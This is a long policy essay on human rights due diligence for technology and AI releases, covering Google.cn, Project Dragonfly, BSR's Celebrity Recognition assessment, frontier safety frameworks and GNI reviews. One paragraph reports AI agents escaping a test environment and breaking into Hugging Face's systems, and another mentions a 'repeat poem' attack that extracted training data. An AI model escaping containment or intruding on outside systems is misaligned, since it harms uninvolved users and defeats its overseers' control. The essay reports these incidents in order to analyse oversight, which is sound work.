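On 22 March 2010, Google began redirecting Google.cn visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google (2010) explained that the Chinese government regarded self-censorship as a non-negotiable legal requirement. Google also set up a public page, updated daily, that listed which of its services people in China could reach.

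The attack was an odd reason to close a search engine. It targeted Gmail accounts, which Google already kept outside China, and ending censorship on Google.cn did not make them safer. The tighter limits on speech were a reason closer to Google's 2006 promise, but Google had never said how much tightening would be too much. It is therefore unclear whether Google would have left without the attack.

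Chinese users lost a fast search engine and gained an uncensored one that their government could filter or block. According to Zheng and Wang, Google became less popular after the withdrawal and was completely blocked from 1 June 2014. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* finds a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge, with a greater fall at firms that had fewer other sources of foreign information. This partly supports Google's original argument, since a censored search engine could still have led an engineer to a foreign patent. The study covers only firms, so it cannot show whether Chinese users as a whole were better off with Google.cn.

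### Project Dragonfly

Ross LaJeunesse, who became Google's first head of policy in Asia in 2010, told the Washington Post that staff proposed new plans for returning to China almost every year. In 2016 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and other executives began to discuss a censored search app, codenamed Dragonfly. Most of what is known about the project comes from leaks to one news site, The Intercept. Its *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) is the main account of the internal review and relies on one named engineer, Yonatan Zunger, and three anonymous employees. Google declined to answer the site's questions.

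The app would have blocked thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest". It would also have recorded users' locations and linked their searches to their phone numbers, on servers run by a Chinese partner, probably in Beijing or Shanghai. The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018) reports that the partner's staff could have added to the list of banned terms, and that the system would have replaced air pollution data with figures from a source in Beijing.

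Dragonfly kept one of Google.cn's 2006 limits in much the same form. According to Slashdot's *Google Plans To Launch Censored Search Engine In China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018), users would still have seen a notice that some results might be missing. But Google had dropped the more important safeguard of keeping identifiable data out of China, so the service could have helped the police find users.

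In January 2017 Google asked Zunger to write the project's privacy review. Zunger warned that people could face interrogation or detention for what they searched for. The finished review, more than a dozen pages long, concluded that Google would have to operate as part of the Communist Party's system of policing and surveillance, and that the company would find it difficult or impossible to refuse government requests or even tell users how their data might be used.

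Zunger said that Scott Beaumont, the head of Google's China business, wanted the review to be a formality. When Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to examine, he said, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Zunger expected to present the report to Pichai and other leaders, but they met in late June 2017 without telling him or the security team. Zunger left for another job and does not know what happened to the report. Managers also warned some staff that they could lose their jobs for discussing Dragonfly with colleagues outside the project.

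In the same month, LaJeunesse proposed a formal human rights programme, hoping it would give him a say in decisions like this one. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, replied that product teams could handle such issues better. LaJeunesse said Walker also worried that a formal commitment would increase the company's legal liability. Google told the Post that it already assessed the human rights impact of its products, and that LaJeunesse's departure in 2019 was part of a reorganisation.

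By mid-2018 Google had made at least two public commitments that covered Dragonfly. It was a founding member of the Global Network Initiative, and in its AI Principles of June 2018 it promised not to "design or deploy" technology whose purpose contravened human rights. In July its head of search, Ben Gomes, told the Dragonfly team to prepare a product that Google could take "off the shelf" and launch quickly.

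### What stopped Dragonfly

The Intercept revealed the project on 1 August 2018. More than 1,400 employees signed an internal letter criticising Google's secrecy, about five resigned, and 16 US lawmakers wrote to Pichai. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter Urges Google Not to Capitulate on Human Rights* (2018), a group of organisations complained that Google had not shown, as international standards require, how it identified and prevented harm. Google replied in October that it was "not close" to launching and would consult others first. Access Now and about 60 other organisations pointed out in December that Gomes had spoken in July of a possible launch in six to nine months.

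Google's own privacy team also learned from the leak that the Dragonfly engineers had been using real searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out which results to censor. Company rules required the privacy team to review this kind of analysis. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), the team confronted the executives in charge, and the engineers lost access to the data. Two sources said this had in effect ended the work.

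An internal safeguard halted the engineering, but only after a news story alerted the people responsible for that safeguard. The formal review had covered the right questions 18 months earlier but changed nothing. This is good evidence that press exposure stopped the work, though it doesn't prove that it prevented a launch. Google still needed Beijing's approval, and staff had heard that the US–China trade war was the main obstacle to getting it.

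Pichai defended Dragonfly as an experiment to learn what Google could offer in China. A company does need to study a product before deciding whether to release it, and a reviewer cannot assess a design that does not exist. But his defence would be stronger if the executives had wanted to hear the review's results.

Google's vice-president for public policy, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing on 16 July 2019 that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). BuzzFeed News found no earlier public use of that word, though Google said its position was not new (*A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated" …*). The company did not rule out returning to search in China.

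### The Celebrity Recognition assessment

Three months after that hearing, Google launched Celebrity Recognition, a tool that identifies famous people in films and television programmes by comparing their faces with a database of licensed pictures. Google commissioned BSR to carry out a human rights assessment while the tool was still in development, and published a summary at launch. The tool is far narrower than a general-purpose model, but the assessment is the closest published precedent for an AI release.

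BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) found that celebrities can be a vulnerable group because they attract large-scale harassment and some had little power when they agreed to the use of their image. Someone could use labelled footage to make fake or hateful videos of them. BSR also warned of risks to children in the database, and that governments might ask media companies to find and remove footage of politically active celebrities.

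| Problem | BSR's recommendation | What Google said it intended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody agrees on who is a celebrity | Include only people who have deliberately sought a public role | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntary media attention |
| People may be in the database against their will | Let them opt out | Remove celebrities from its database on request |
| Customers could use the tool for surveillance or censorship | Approve each customer | Accept only entertainment, media and sports companies that declare a permitted use |
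| News, amateur video and security camera footage carry more risk than films | Limit the footage in the contract | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has adequate consent to use |

These limits have gaps. An opt-out protects only people who know about the database, and the definition of a celebrity could include a child actor. BSR acknowledged that Google had little insight into what customers did with the tool, so it recommended that Google regularly discuss misuse with them. BSR warned that such a product might recognise people of some races more accurately than others, but it did not review data on the tool's performance, which Google examined separately.

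BSR and Google both say the assessment shaped the product. Google Cloud called BSR's input "essential" to the tool's capabilities and policies, and Google's *Respecting rights* says the assessment helped managers think about product problems in a new way. But Google paid for the assessment and had an interest in the answer. VentureBeat reported that the tool launched only for media and entertainment customers who passed a manual review, which matches BSR's advice on approving customers. An outsider can't tell how much of this was new without a description of the product before BSR got involved. A tool for searching films might have gone only to media companies anyway. Google also faced pressure over face recognition from its own staff, members of Congress and a coalition of 70 civil rights groups, according to the ACLU of Northern California.

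### The three questions

| Question | Google.cn | Dragonfly | Celebrity Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the diligence come before the decision? | Yes, by Google's account | Before any launch, but after executives had decided to develop it | Yes, during development |
| Did it change the decision? | Probably, since Google reviewed each service and kept email and blogs out of China | No, until the leak | Probably, but the original design is unpublished |
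| Did the people at risk fare better? | Users probably did better than with Chinese competitors; writers whose pages Google removed did not | Nobody used the app, so it imprisoned nobody, but the review cannot take the credit | Unknown |

Google handled its diligence better for Google.cn in 2005, before the UN Guiding Principles existed, than for Dragonfly in 2017, when the Principles were six years old. Senior managers debated Google.cn for more than a year and evidently listened, while the executives behind Dragonfly treated the reviewers as an obstacle. A company's published commitments are therefore a poor guide to whether its next assessment will affect a launch.

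### Exit conditions fixed in advance

Before a limited release, the developer should write down what would make it suspend or withdraw the product. Google could have done this for Google.cn with figures it already had. It could have promised to leave if filtering affected more than 2 per cent of searches, if people in China could no longer reach Google.com, or if the government banned the notices about missing results. Human Rights Watch could then have held it to the promise.

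For a hosted chatbot in a country that censors speech, the conditions might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The government demands that the model refuse questions about elections or abuses by officials | Challenge the demand, and withdraw if it still stands after 60 days |
| A new law requires the company to store identifiable chats in the country | Withdraw before it takes effect |
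| The government forbids the company to tell users that it is withholding answers | Withdraw at once |
| The police use a chat to arrest someone for peaceful speech | Suspend storage of chats the same day and reassess the whole service |

A government that knows the developer's fixed conditions for leaving can keep its demands just short of triggering them. The developer should therefore be free to leave earlier than the conditions require, but should stay longer only if it publishes its reasons. Conditions for leaving are useless for published weights, which nobody can withdraw. For open-weight releases, the developer has to set conditions for publication instead, and keep the weights private until the model meets them.

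Leaving can also harm people, as the Chinese firms' loss of foreign knowledge suggests. A developer should plan how it will warn users, let them take copies of their work and delete its data about them. It should also plan for its local staff. Google announced that executives in the United States had decided to stop censoring and had not involved its employees in China, so nobody there could fairly be held responsible.

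### Limits that outsiders can check

Outsiders could test some of Google.cn's limits. Anyone could see the notices, and Human Rights Watch could compare Google.cn's results with its competitors'. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (2011) tested about 45,000 keywords on several search engines in China. But nobody could compare Google's removals with what the law required, because the list of banned terms was secret. Outsiders can read Celebrity Recognition's rules for customers but cannot see whether customers follow them.

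If two limits would protect people equally well, a developer should choose the one that outsiders can test. Researchers can ask a chatbot to identify a stranger in a photograph and see whether it refuses, or try to open an account from an excluded country. A restriction to approved users is harder to check, so the developer should publish how many applicants it accepted and rejected, and let an independent reviewer examine a sample of the applications. If a government requires the model to avoid certain subjects, the developer should publish the subjects and the law behind each one. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the exact wording that triggers a filter against weapons advice, but they can still publish how often the filter fails.

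### A named person able to refuse

Zunger said he could not sign off on Dragonfly "in good conscience", but the project could continue without his signature. A developer should name one person who must approve each release in writing, and who can refuse. That person should not report to whoever runs the product, and no confidentiality rule should keep them from the product's documents, its staff or the meeting that decides its future. Google's AI review process, as the company describes it, partly meets this standard because reviewers can decide against pursuing an application. But a group of reviewers can share responsibility for a bad decision so widely that no one is accountable for it.

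One person can also be wrong, or so cautious that useful products never reach anyone. The chief executive should therefore be able to overrule a refusal, but only by giving written reasons and sending the board a copy of the original objection. Under that rule, Pichai could still have gone ahead with Dragonfly in 2017, but he would have had to read Zunger's report and sign a written answer to it.

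## What frontier developers do before release today

Frontier developers run formal checks before releasing a model, and some can stop a launch, which Google's privacy review of Dragonfly could not. But the checks they describe publicly mostly concern a few catastrophic risks. As of December 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or the Chinese developer DeepSeek is known to have published a full human rights impact assessment of a general-purpose model, or to have made a release depend on one.

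### Policies and responsibilities at six developers

Google, Meta and Microsoft have public policies that commit them to the Guiding Principles. Alexandria Walden of Google said on a panel that the company's board reviews human rights risks, that a human rights programme works across its products, and that its AI Principles build on this commitment (Digital Watch, *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management*, 2025). In February 2025, however, Google rewrote the AI Principles and dropped its 2018 promise not to design or deploy technology whose purpose contravened human rights. The new text still refers to human rights, but the old promise gave outsiders a more definite standard for judging a product.

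Microsoft comes closest to asking about rights at a fixed point in development. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Governance and Management* (2025) describes a board committee that oversees responsible AI, a council of senior leaders, and a central team that reviews "sensitive uses". Under Microsoft's published internal standard, a possible threat to human rights is one ground for classifying a use as sensitive. Microsoft also commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its cloud and AI business with US public bodies, after shareholders raised concerns about sales to police and immigration authorities. The resulting report, published in 2023, is a human rights impact assessment, but it examines what one group of customers might do with products already on sale, so it could not inform the original decision to release them.

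Meta's 2021 human rights policy, as quoted by BSR, covers building, testing and deploying AI products. The policy should therefore have applied when Meta published the weights of its Llama models, a step it could not reverse. No public assessment shows how the policy affected those releases.

OpenAI's practice is harder to establish. In 2024 the company advertised for a Human Rights Lead, whose duties included building a framework for regular impact assessments of current and future models. The lead would collaborate, educate and report, but had no stated power over launches. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI built the framework. In May 2026 Amnesty International (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their human rights policies for military uses of generative AI. In a two-page reply, OpenAI (2026) cited its usage policies, its contract with the Pentagon and its Model Spec, the published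 rules for how its models should behave. The reply mentioned neither the Guiding Principles nor an impact assessment. OpenAI also argued that military use of AI is becoming unavoidable, so the relevant question is how to reduce the harm. In an assessment under the Principles, OpenAI would also consider whether to supply a particular army at all.

OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated in October 2026, and Google's *Supplier Code of Conduct* both list the Guiding Principles among the standards they are based on. These codes apply to suppliers, not to the companies' own model releases.

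Anthropic has no known policy that mentions the Principles, and it had not answered Amnesty's letter by the time Amnesty published OpenAI's reply. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate framework for complying with laws such as California's SB 53, which covers frontier models. In *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business welcomed the company's limits on military use as an attempt to set boundaries in advance.

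DeepSeek has disclosed the least about human rights. According to Amnesty International, Chinese authorities are adopting DeepSeek's R1 model in areas from public services to the justice system, so an assessor would have to consider the right to a fair trial. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1, including tests in several languages, in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights.

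| Developer | Public commitment to the Guiding Principles | Known responsibility for human rights or AI risk | Main public check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For suppliers; none known for its own releases | Advertised for a Human Rights Lead in 2024; an internal safety group reviews catastrophic risks | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | None known | No human rights role known | Responsible Scaling Policy |
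| Google | Yes | Human rights programme, with board review | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Yes | Role of human rights staff in model releases unknown | Its own frontier safety framework |
| Microsoft | Yes | Board committee, senior council and central responsible AI team | Sensitive-use review, and its own frontier framework |
| DeepSeek | None known | None known | None known |

A company listed as "None known" may still do human rights work internally. Amnesty International wrote to AI companies about web scraping, and its *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) reports that Google and DeepSeek were among those that had not replied by publication. Yet Google has a human rights programme, so not replying is weak evidence about what a company does internally. Some companies have also commissioned assessments of generative AI products from BSR that remain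 unpublished. But a company that keeps all its assessments private still falls short of Principle 21, which calls for formal reporting where severe harm is possible.

A human rights team may also have little influence. BSR found that these teams, like AI ethics teams, seldom have the authority to impose a strategy and have to persuade the research, product and sales teams. Smaller generative AI companies often have no human rights expertise, or only a single "lead". BSR knew of no company that had effectively adopted all the governance practices it recommends, which include board oversight and bonuses that reward compliance.

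### OpenAI's framework and system card, step by step

A frontier safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what protection it will add if a model has them. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests and safeguards. The table compares two OpenAI documents from 2025 with the due diligence steps. OpenAI has since released newer models, whose system cards may differ in detail.

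| Step | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | GPT-5 system card, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify harms | Tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | Also tests for hate, self-harm, sexual content involving children, disclosure of personal data, stereotyping and wrong health answers |
| Consult | Allows for outside expert advice, with no duty to consult people at risk | Outside specialists tried to make the model misbehave |
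| Rank by severity | Counts a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Reports each test separately, without ranking harms by severity |
| Act | Requires safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Treats the model as High for biological and chemical risk, and describes the added safeguards |
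| Communicate | Commits OpenAI to publishing results with major releases | Gives test results and explains the decision on biological risk |
| Remedy | None | None |

The framework is stronger than many human rights assessments at turning findings into action. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

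The framework is weaker at finding harms. To enter a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition resembles remediability in the UN test, but the Guiding Principles let a harm count as severe on one criterion alone, while the framework requires all five. "Net new" excludes harms that people could already cause without frontier AI. Stalkers could already find former partners, so a man who uses a model to do this faster causes no "net new" harm. The threshold of thousands of victims would also exclude this case. OpenAI may address it elsewhere, such as through its usage policies, but not through the process that can hold back a release.

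The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A competitor's conduct would not reduce OpenAI's responsibility under the Guiding Principles.

An incident in 2026 tested how OpenAI tracks problems during internal use. Its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Domino and Weedon (2026) note in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that an OpenAI team had already seen an agent from the experiment reach the internet in May. OpenAI said afterwards that it would revisit the framework. Such an intrusion could harm Hugging Face's users, who had no part in the experiment, and a human rights assessment limited to public launches would also have missed them.

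### Rights covered and rights left out

Developers' safety documents cover more human rights than they name. Tests for weapons and violence protect life and security, and filters against sexual images of children protect children's rights. Anthropic describes threat models that it develops with outside experts, and links to its work on child safety and elections. This work can be useful without using the language of rights, but it covers some rights better than others.

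On non-discrimination, the GPT-5 system card includes a test with questions that invite the model to fall back on a stereotype when the text does not give the answer. A good score is some evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't show whether the model marks down job applicants because of their names or gives worse benefits advice in some dialects.

For privacy, the card reports tests of whether the model discloses personal data in its answers. Amnesty International notes that in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to release personal data from its training set by telling it to repeat the word "poem". Such tests cannot show whether collecting the data was acceptable, because a model that never reveals a medical record may still have been trained on one. Amnesty reports that GPT-3's training relied on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages from at least 60 million domains. The opt-outs that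 Google and Meta offer do not remove data already scraped from the web.

OpenAI tested GPT-5's knowledge with exam questions in more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. To assess risks to freedom of expression for speakers of minority languages, a developer would also need to know how often the model wrongly refuses requests in each language, and how often it mistranslates posts in ways that lead moderators to delete them.

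**Political participation.** Amnesty International cites a study by the Dutch data protection authority, which found that chatbots gave distorted voting advice, underrepresenting centrist parties and steering users towards the far right or the green-labour alliance. Such advice could affect an election, but it would not bring a model near a threshold for catastrophic risk.

Release documents rarely discuss the people who lose income to a model or the people who label its data. OpenAI's supplier code does require suppliers to warn labellers about distressing material before hiring them, let them decline such tasks without losing pay they are legally owed, and provide psychological support where needed. The code covers people who rate a model's answers or try to break its safeguards, so it protects some of the workers whose results appear in system cards. But the cards do not report whether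 suppliers complied, which a developer could easily add.

The supplier code also asks data centre operators to track emissions and water use and to support consultation with affected communities. In *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, Nowak and van Veen (2026) argue that these effects belong in a human rights analysis. They have complained about OpenAI to UN human rights experts, citing an estimate that the company could add 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2030. They compare this five-year total with a single year of combined emissions from Norway and Ireland. OpenAI's average would be about 23 million tonnes a year, still a large amount for one company. The estimate is a projection, and a single model release accounts for only part of it. Developers should consider these emissions when they plan data centres and training runs, because they have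 already used much of the energy by launch.

### Whether developers consulted affected people

Developers consult many outsiders before release, but mostly technical specialists, such as biologists who can tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work and security researchers who can find a way around a filter. Principle 18 calls for human rights expertise and consultation with people at risk, which these specialists cannot replace. For example, a woman who has hidden from a violent partner knows which small details give away an address, including some that a jailbreak specialist may miss.

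In 2023 Anthropic also worked with about 1,000 members of the American public on an experimental set of principles for a model. This was more open than writing the principles in private, but a sample of the public is unlikely to include many refugees or political prisoners. The participants also chose general values instead of examining a planned release.

The right people to consult may differ greatly even within one country. At the panel, Jhalak Mrignayani Kakkar of India's Centre for Communication Governance said the effects of AI vary between urban, semi-urban and rural India. A developer that speaks only to a digital rights group in Delhi could miss a farmer who gets loan advice from a voice assistant. OpenAI's 2024 advertisement included dialogue with "affected communities", but no public record connects such dialogue to a decision on a particular model.

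### Why laboratories prefer thresholds, principles and constitutions

Thresholds for catastrophic risk let a developer hold every model to the same measurable limit, but human rights law provides no such number. Digital Watch lists uncertainty about thresholds and the lack of a standard assessment method among the problems the panel left unresolved. Catastrophic risks also deserve special attention because a developer may have no chance to correct a mistake. Domino and Weedon add that company taxonomies help staff set priorities, share a vocabulary and satisfy regulators, who have also concentrated on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

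Company principles take less work to write and are easier to adapt. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* (2026) includes principles such as "empowerment", "universal prosperity" and "resilience". They let a company describe the future it wants, including benefits that a list of harms would leave out. But nobody can show that a company has breached them. OpenAI wants everyone to be able to have "an excellent life", but an illustrator who loses her income to OpenAI's image generator cannot tell from that statement whether the company owes her anything.

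Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour it wants. Fortune (2026) reported that the company believes a model needs broad principles to exercise good judgement in new situations, because mechanical rules won't cover them all. That is a good reason to give a model principles, since no human can assess each of its conversations in advance. The 2023 version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. But a constitution only affects how the model behaves, so staff still have to decide whether to open the service in a new country, how long to keep its chats, and whether to compensate somebody it has harmed.

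Another objection concerns the rights approach itself. Richard Ringfield of BSR told the panel that many of AI's largest effects, such as changes to education and employment, will fall on society as a whole more than on individuals. If every pupil learns slightly less because chatbots do their homework, it may be hard to identify anyone whose right to education the developer has infringed. Kakkar replied that lawyers are extending some rights, such as privacy, to groups. This helps with identifiable communities, but probably not with slow changes that affect everyone.

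The best reply to the laboratories is that human rights add things the other methods lack, including a list that the developer did not write. Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of Women@TheTable called ethical principles "very a la carte", whereas human rights law "has been agreed by everybody". That overstates the agreement, because the United States has not ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights. Under Principle 12, however, both covenants apply to companies whatever their home government has ratified, so an American developer cannot leave out rights relating to work, or a Chinese developer free expression, by saying that its own principles do not mention them.

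The Guiding Principles also require consultation and remedy. A laboratory could meet every threshold in its framework without consulting anyone it might harm or planning how to remedy that harm. Domino and Weedon argue that words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" encourage this by presenting harm as a technical problem and sidelining accountability. Their criticism fits the OpenAI framework, but it does not show that capability tests are a mistake, since a filter against biological weapons can protect millions of people whatever its designers call it.

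A developer can combine the methods, using the list of rights to decide what to look for, thresholds to decide when a measured danger is too great, and a constitution to guide the model in situations nobody foresaw.

### Attaching an assessment to the release gate

A release gate is a point that a model cannot pass until somebody has reviewed the evidence and given approval. Developers with safety frameworks already have one. Adding a human rights assessment to that review is better than creating a separate process, which busy product teams could treat as optional. BSR gives the example of Cisco, a network equipment company that built its human rights, security and privacy principles into a development process all its teams must follow. The telecoms group Telenor likewise examines human rights, security, privacy and data governance together.

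The main difficulty is that a full assessment can take longer than the time between releases. BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar took about four months. A developer that releases a version every three weeks would release five or six in that time, so it cannot repeat a full assessment for each. It can instead do most of the work once for a family of models that share the same basic design, data sources and purpose.

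| When | Work | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Once per model family, starting before training | Map the harms, consult people at risk, examine training data and labelling contracts, rank by severity, and set conditions for release | The human rights lead and the head of research; a board committee receives the full assessment |
| Every version | List what has changed, repeat the tests for the most severe harms, and check the conditions | The person with power to refuse the release |
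| After a trigger, such as a new country, memory, a government customer or a report of serious harm | Reopen the affected part of the assessment and consult again | The same person, with written advice from the human rights lead |
| Before publishing weights | Complete a full assessment of that version, including what happens once strangers remove its safeguards | The same person and the chief executive |

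The conditions make the short check quick. In the family assessment, the developer might find that threats in Burmese are among the gravest risks and decide that its filter may miss no more than 5 per cent of them. That figure should come from testing and from people who know the country. When a new version arrives, engineers can run the Burmese tests automatically alongside the weapons tests. If the filter now misses 9 per cent, the developer can repair it, release the version without Burmese support, or delay the release, and it does not have to repeat the interviews.

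In a three-week cycle, the product team could submit its list of changes on the first day. Testing could take the next eight or nine days, and the signatory could decide by the end of the second week, leaving a week to fix any failure. A standing panel of people from the groups most at risk could answer questions within days, under a confidentiality agreement. If a change is too large for the panel to judge in that time, the developer should treat it as a trigger, hold back the feature and release the rest of the version.

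Small declines can add up if each version passes whenever it is no more than one percentage point worse than the version before. A filter that starts by missing 4 per cent of threats could miss 16 per cent after twelve versions without failing a check. At three-week intervals, that would take about eight months. The developer should therefore compare every version with the limit in the family assessment, and set a date for renewing that assessment even if nothing has triggered a renewal.

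Some releases are too urgent to delay for two weeks. If a flaw is exposing users' chats, delaying the repair to complete a human rights form would harm the people the form is meant to protect. The signatory could approve an emergency fix the same day if it adds no new feature and the team completes the tests afterwards.

Staff who know that a "severe" rating will delay a launch have a reason to write "moderate". Kakkar suggested at the panel that companies may examine themselves more honestly when a finding has no automatic penalty. But the Dragonfly review was honest and had no effect, so findings still need consequences. The developer can separate the roles so that the human rights lead, who has no launch target, rates the harm, the product team proposes a safeguard, and the signatory decides whether the safeguard is enough. The lead's original rating should stay in the file even if the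 signatory disagrees with it.

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that the same gate should apply before internal use. The short check would identify which outside systems the model could reach, whose data they hold, and who will stop the experiment if an agent escapes. A team that sees an agent reach the internet in May should be able to report this directly to the signatory, who can suspend the experiment until the team has explained it.

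## Who checks the assessment

At the release gate described above, the developer's own staff rate the harms and decide whether to launch, so someone outside the company should be able to check their work. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) runs the most established outside check on technology companies, reviewing its members every two to three years. Companies also pay consultants for assessments, and civil society groups judge companies based on what the companies publish.

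### Origins and members of the Global Network Initiative

GNI grew out of the controversies over Yahoo and Google in China. Companies, human rights groups, investors and academics began serious talks in 2006. In *The Internet, Human Rights, and the Private Sector*, Michael Samway, a founding board member, recalled that the companies distrusted the human rights groups and one another. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) reports that GNI launched in 2008 with 22 members. The three companies among them were Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

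GNI's principles cover freedom of expression and privacy, and deal mainly with governments that order companies to remove content, hand over user data or restrict communications. A member should ask for the demand in writing, expect the government to follow its own legal procedures, interpret the demand narrowly and keep a record of it. In some cases it should challenge the demand in court. These rules turn Principle 23 into company procedures. If Yahoo had followed them in 2004, somebody able to question the order about Shi Tao would probably have seen it before the Beijing office complied.

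The Global Network Initiative (GNI) added 19 members in 2025 and now has 125, according to its *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its *Assessment FAQ* lists 15 companies due for review in the current cycle, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, telecoms operators such as Orange, and equipment makers such as Nokia. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not on the list, which shows that GNI had no plans to review them in this cycle. Any of the three may still have joined, because the list leaves out observers, which GNI does not review, and may leave out very recent members.

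### How GNI reviews a company

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the current rules. A new member assesses itself after one year. For later, independent assessments, the company chooses a GNI-accredited assessor, negotiates the fee and pays it.

Other members can challenge the choice of assessor if they doubt its independence, and GNI's board then decides. For 12 months after the assessment, the people who did it cannot take a job at the company or do GNI-related work for it. That period ends well before the next assessment is due, so an assessor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the company.

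The assessor examines the company's procedures and a set of cases. The company may draft most of the report, which the assessor then checks against documents and interviews, but the assessor must write the comments on each case and the recommendations. Having the company write the first draft saves money, but it lets the company frame the story before the assessor has formed a view.

A typical assessment has eight cases. GNI suggests at least two on expression, two on privacy and two on due diligence. The due diligence cases should show how the findings affected the company's decisions. Members from outside the companies nominate cases, and the company and the assessor agree on the final set. A company can therefore keep an awkward case out, but the assessor must list the rejected nomination in the report and explain why it was rejected.

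The company may withhold information to comply with the law or its contracts, to protect legal advice or users' privacy, or for competitive reasons. The assessor has to state whether the remaining access was sufficient. The company also reviews the draft twice and can remove confidential material. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that companies limited assessors' access in the first cycle, partly by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects legal advice. This could be a serious limit, because lawyers often handle government demands.

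A task force of GNI members gets three weeks to read the report on a secure website, without downloading or printing it. The members then spend at least an hour on each company, questioning it and its assessor. They vote on whether the company is trying in good faith to put GNI's principles into practice and is improving. A favourable decision needs votes from two-thirds of the task force and at least half of each group, and the company under review cannot vote. The toolkit includes a sample voting form.

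| Group | Votes | Minimum in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 |
| Human rights and other civil society groups | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
| Whole task force | 12 | 8 |

The companies cannot approve a fellow company without support from every other group, so the single investor could block approval. The rules are less clear about a decision against a company. If it needs the same majority, at least three companies would have to vote against another company, which might be their customer or supplier. GNI's board, which represents the same four groups, makes the final decision.

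Good faith is a lenient standard. It concerns effort and progress, so a company could meet it even if one of its disclosures put a user in prison. Eight cases chosen with the company's agreement also cannot show how it usually behaves, though GNI is right to argue that nobody could check every one of the thousands of government requests a large company receives each year.

GNI publishes its decision on each company, along with general lessons. The company can keep any non-public information out of GNI's report, and it describes its own results in a format it chooses. If GNI finds a serious problem, it can expect a correction plan from the company, place the company under special review for at least 120 days, or end its membership.

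### The results so far

In the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) 2021/22 assessment cycle, assessors examined 88 cases at 11 companies and held 114 interviews with key staff. All 11, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, received favourable decisions, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). In 2015/16, GNI found all five companies under review "compliant", meaning they were making good-faith efforts. It now advises companies not to use that word when describing their results.

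The fifth cycle is still under way. Six companies completed assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African telecoms company MTN, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Global Network Initiative's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) describes some of the recommendations:

- Zoom should set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction.
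- MTN should simplify its human rights playbook for regional staff who are not experts.
- Wikimedia should write down standard procedures for answering government demands.

GNI's announcement of the 2025 assessments mentions no adverse decision, and none is publicly known from earlier cycles. Results for companies assessed in 2026, including Microsoft, are due in 2027.

Companies that volunteer for review may already take these two rights seriously, which would explain why none has failed. Or the standard may be too low for any company to fail. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the assessors' reports. GNI could publish the vote on each company, the number of nominated cases left out, and how often missing information affected a review. None of these figures would identify a user or help a government defeat a company's objections.

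### What GNI has achieved

Samway credits GNI with direct improvements at its member companies, including the use of human rights impact assessments, clearer guidelines on removing content and disclosing data, and more openness with users. He also argues that companies have more leverage over governments when they act together and with human rights groups. In 2025 GNI coordinated responses to government-ordered network shutdowns in several places, including Iran and Tanzania.

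Most of the praise comes from insiders. Human Rights First (2014), which had a seat on GNI's board, called GNI's first public report on its assessments a major milestone. Its judgement may still be right, since board members could read more of the evidence than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check it against the same evidence.

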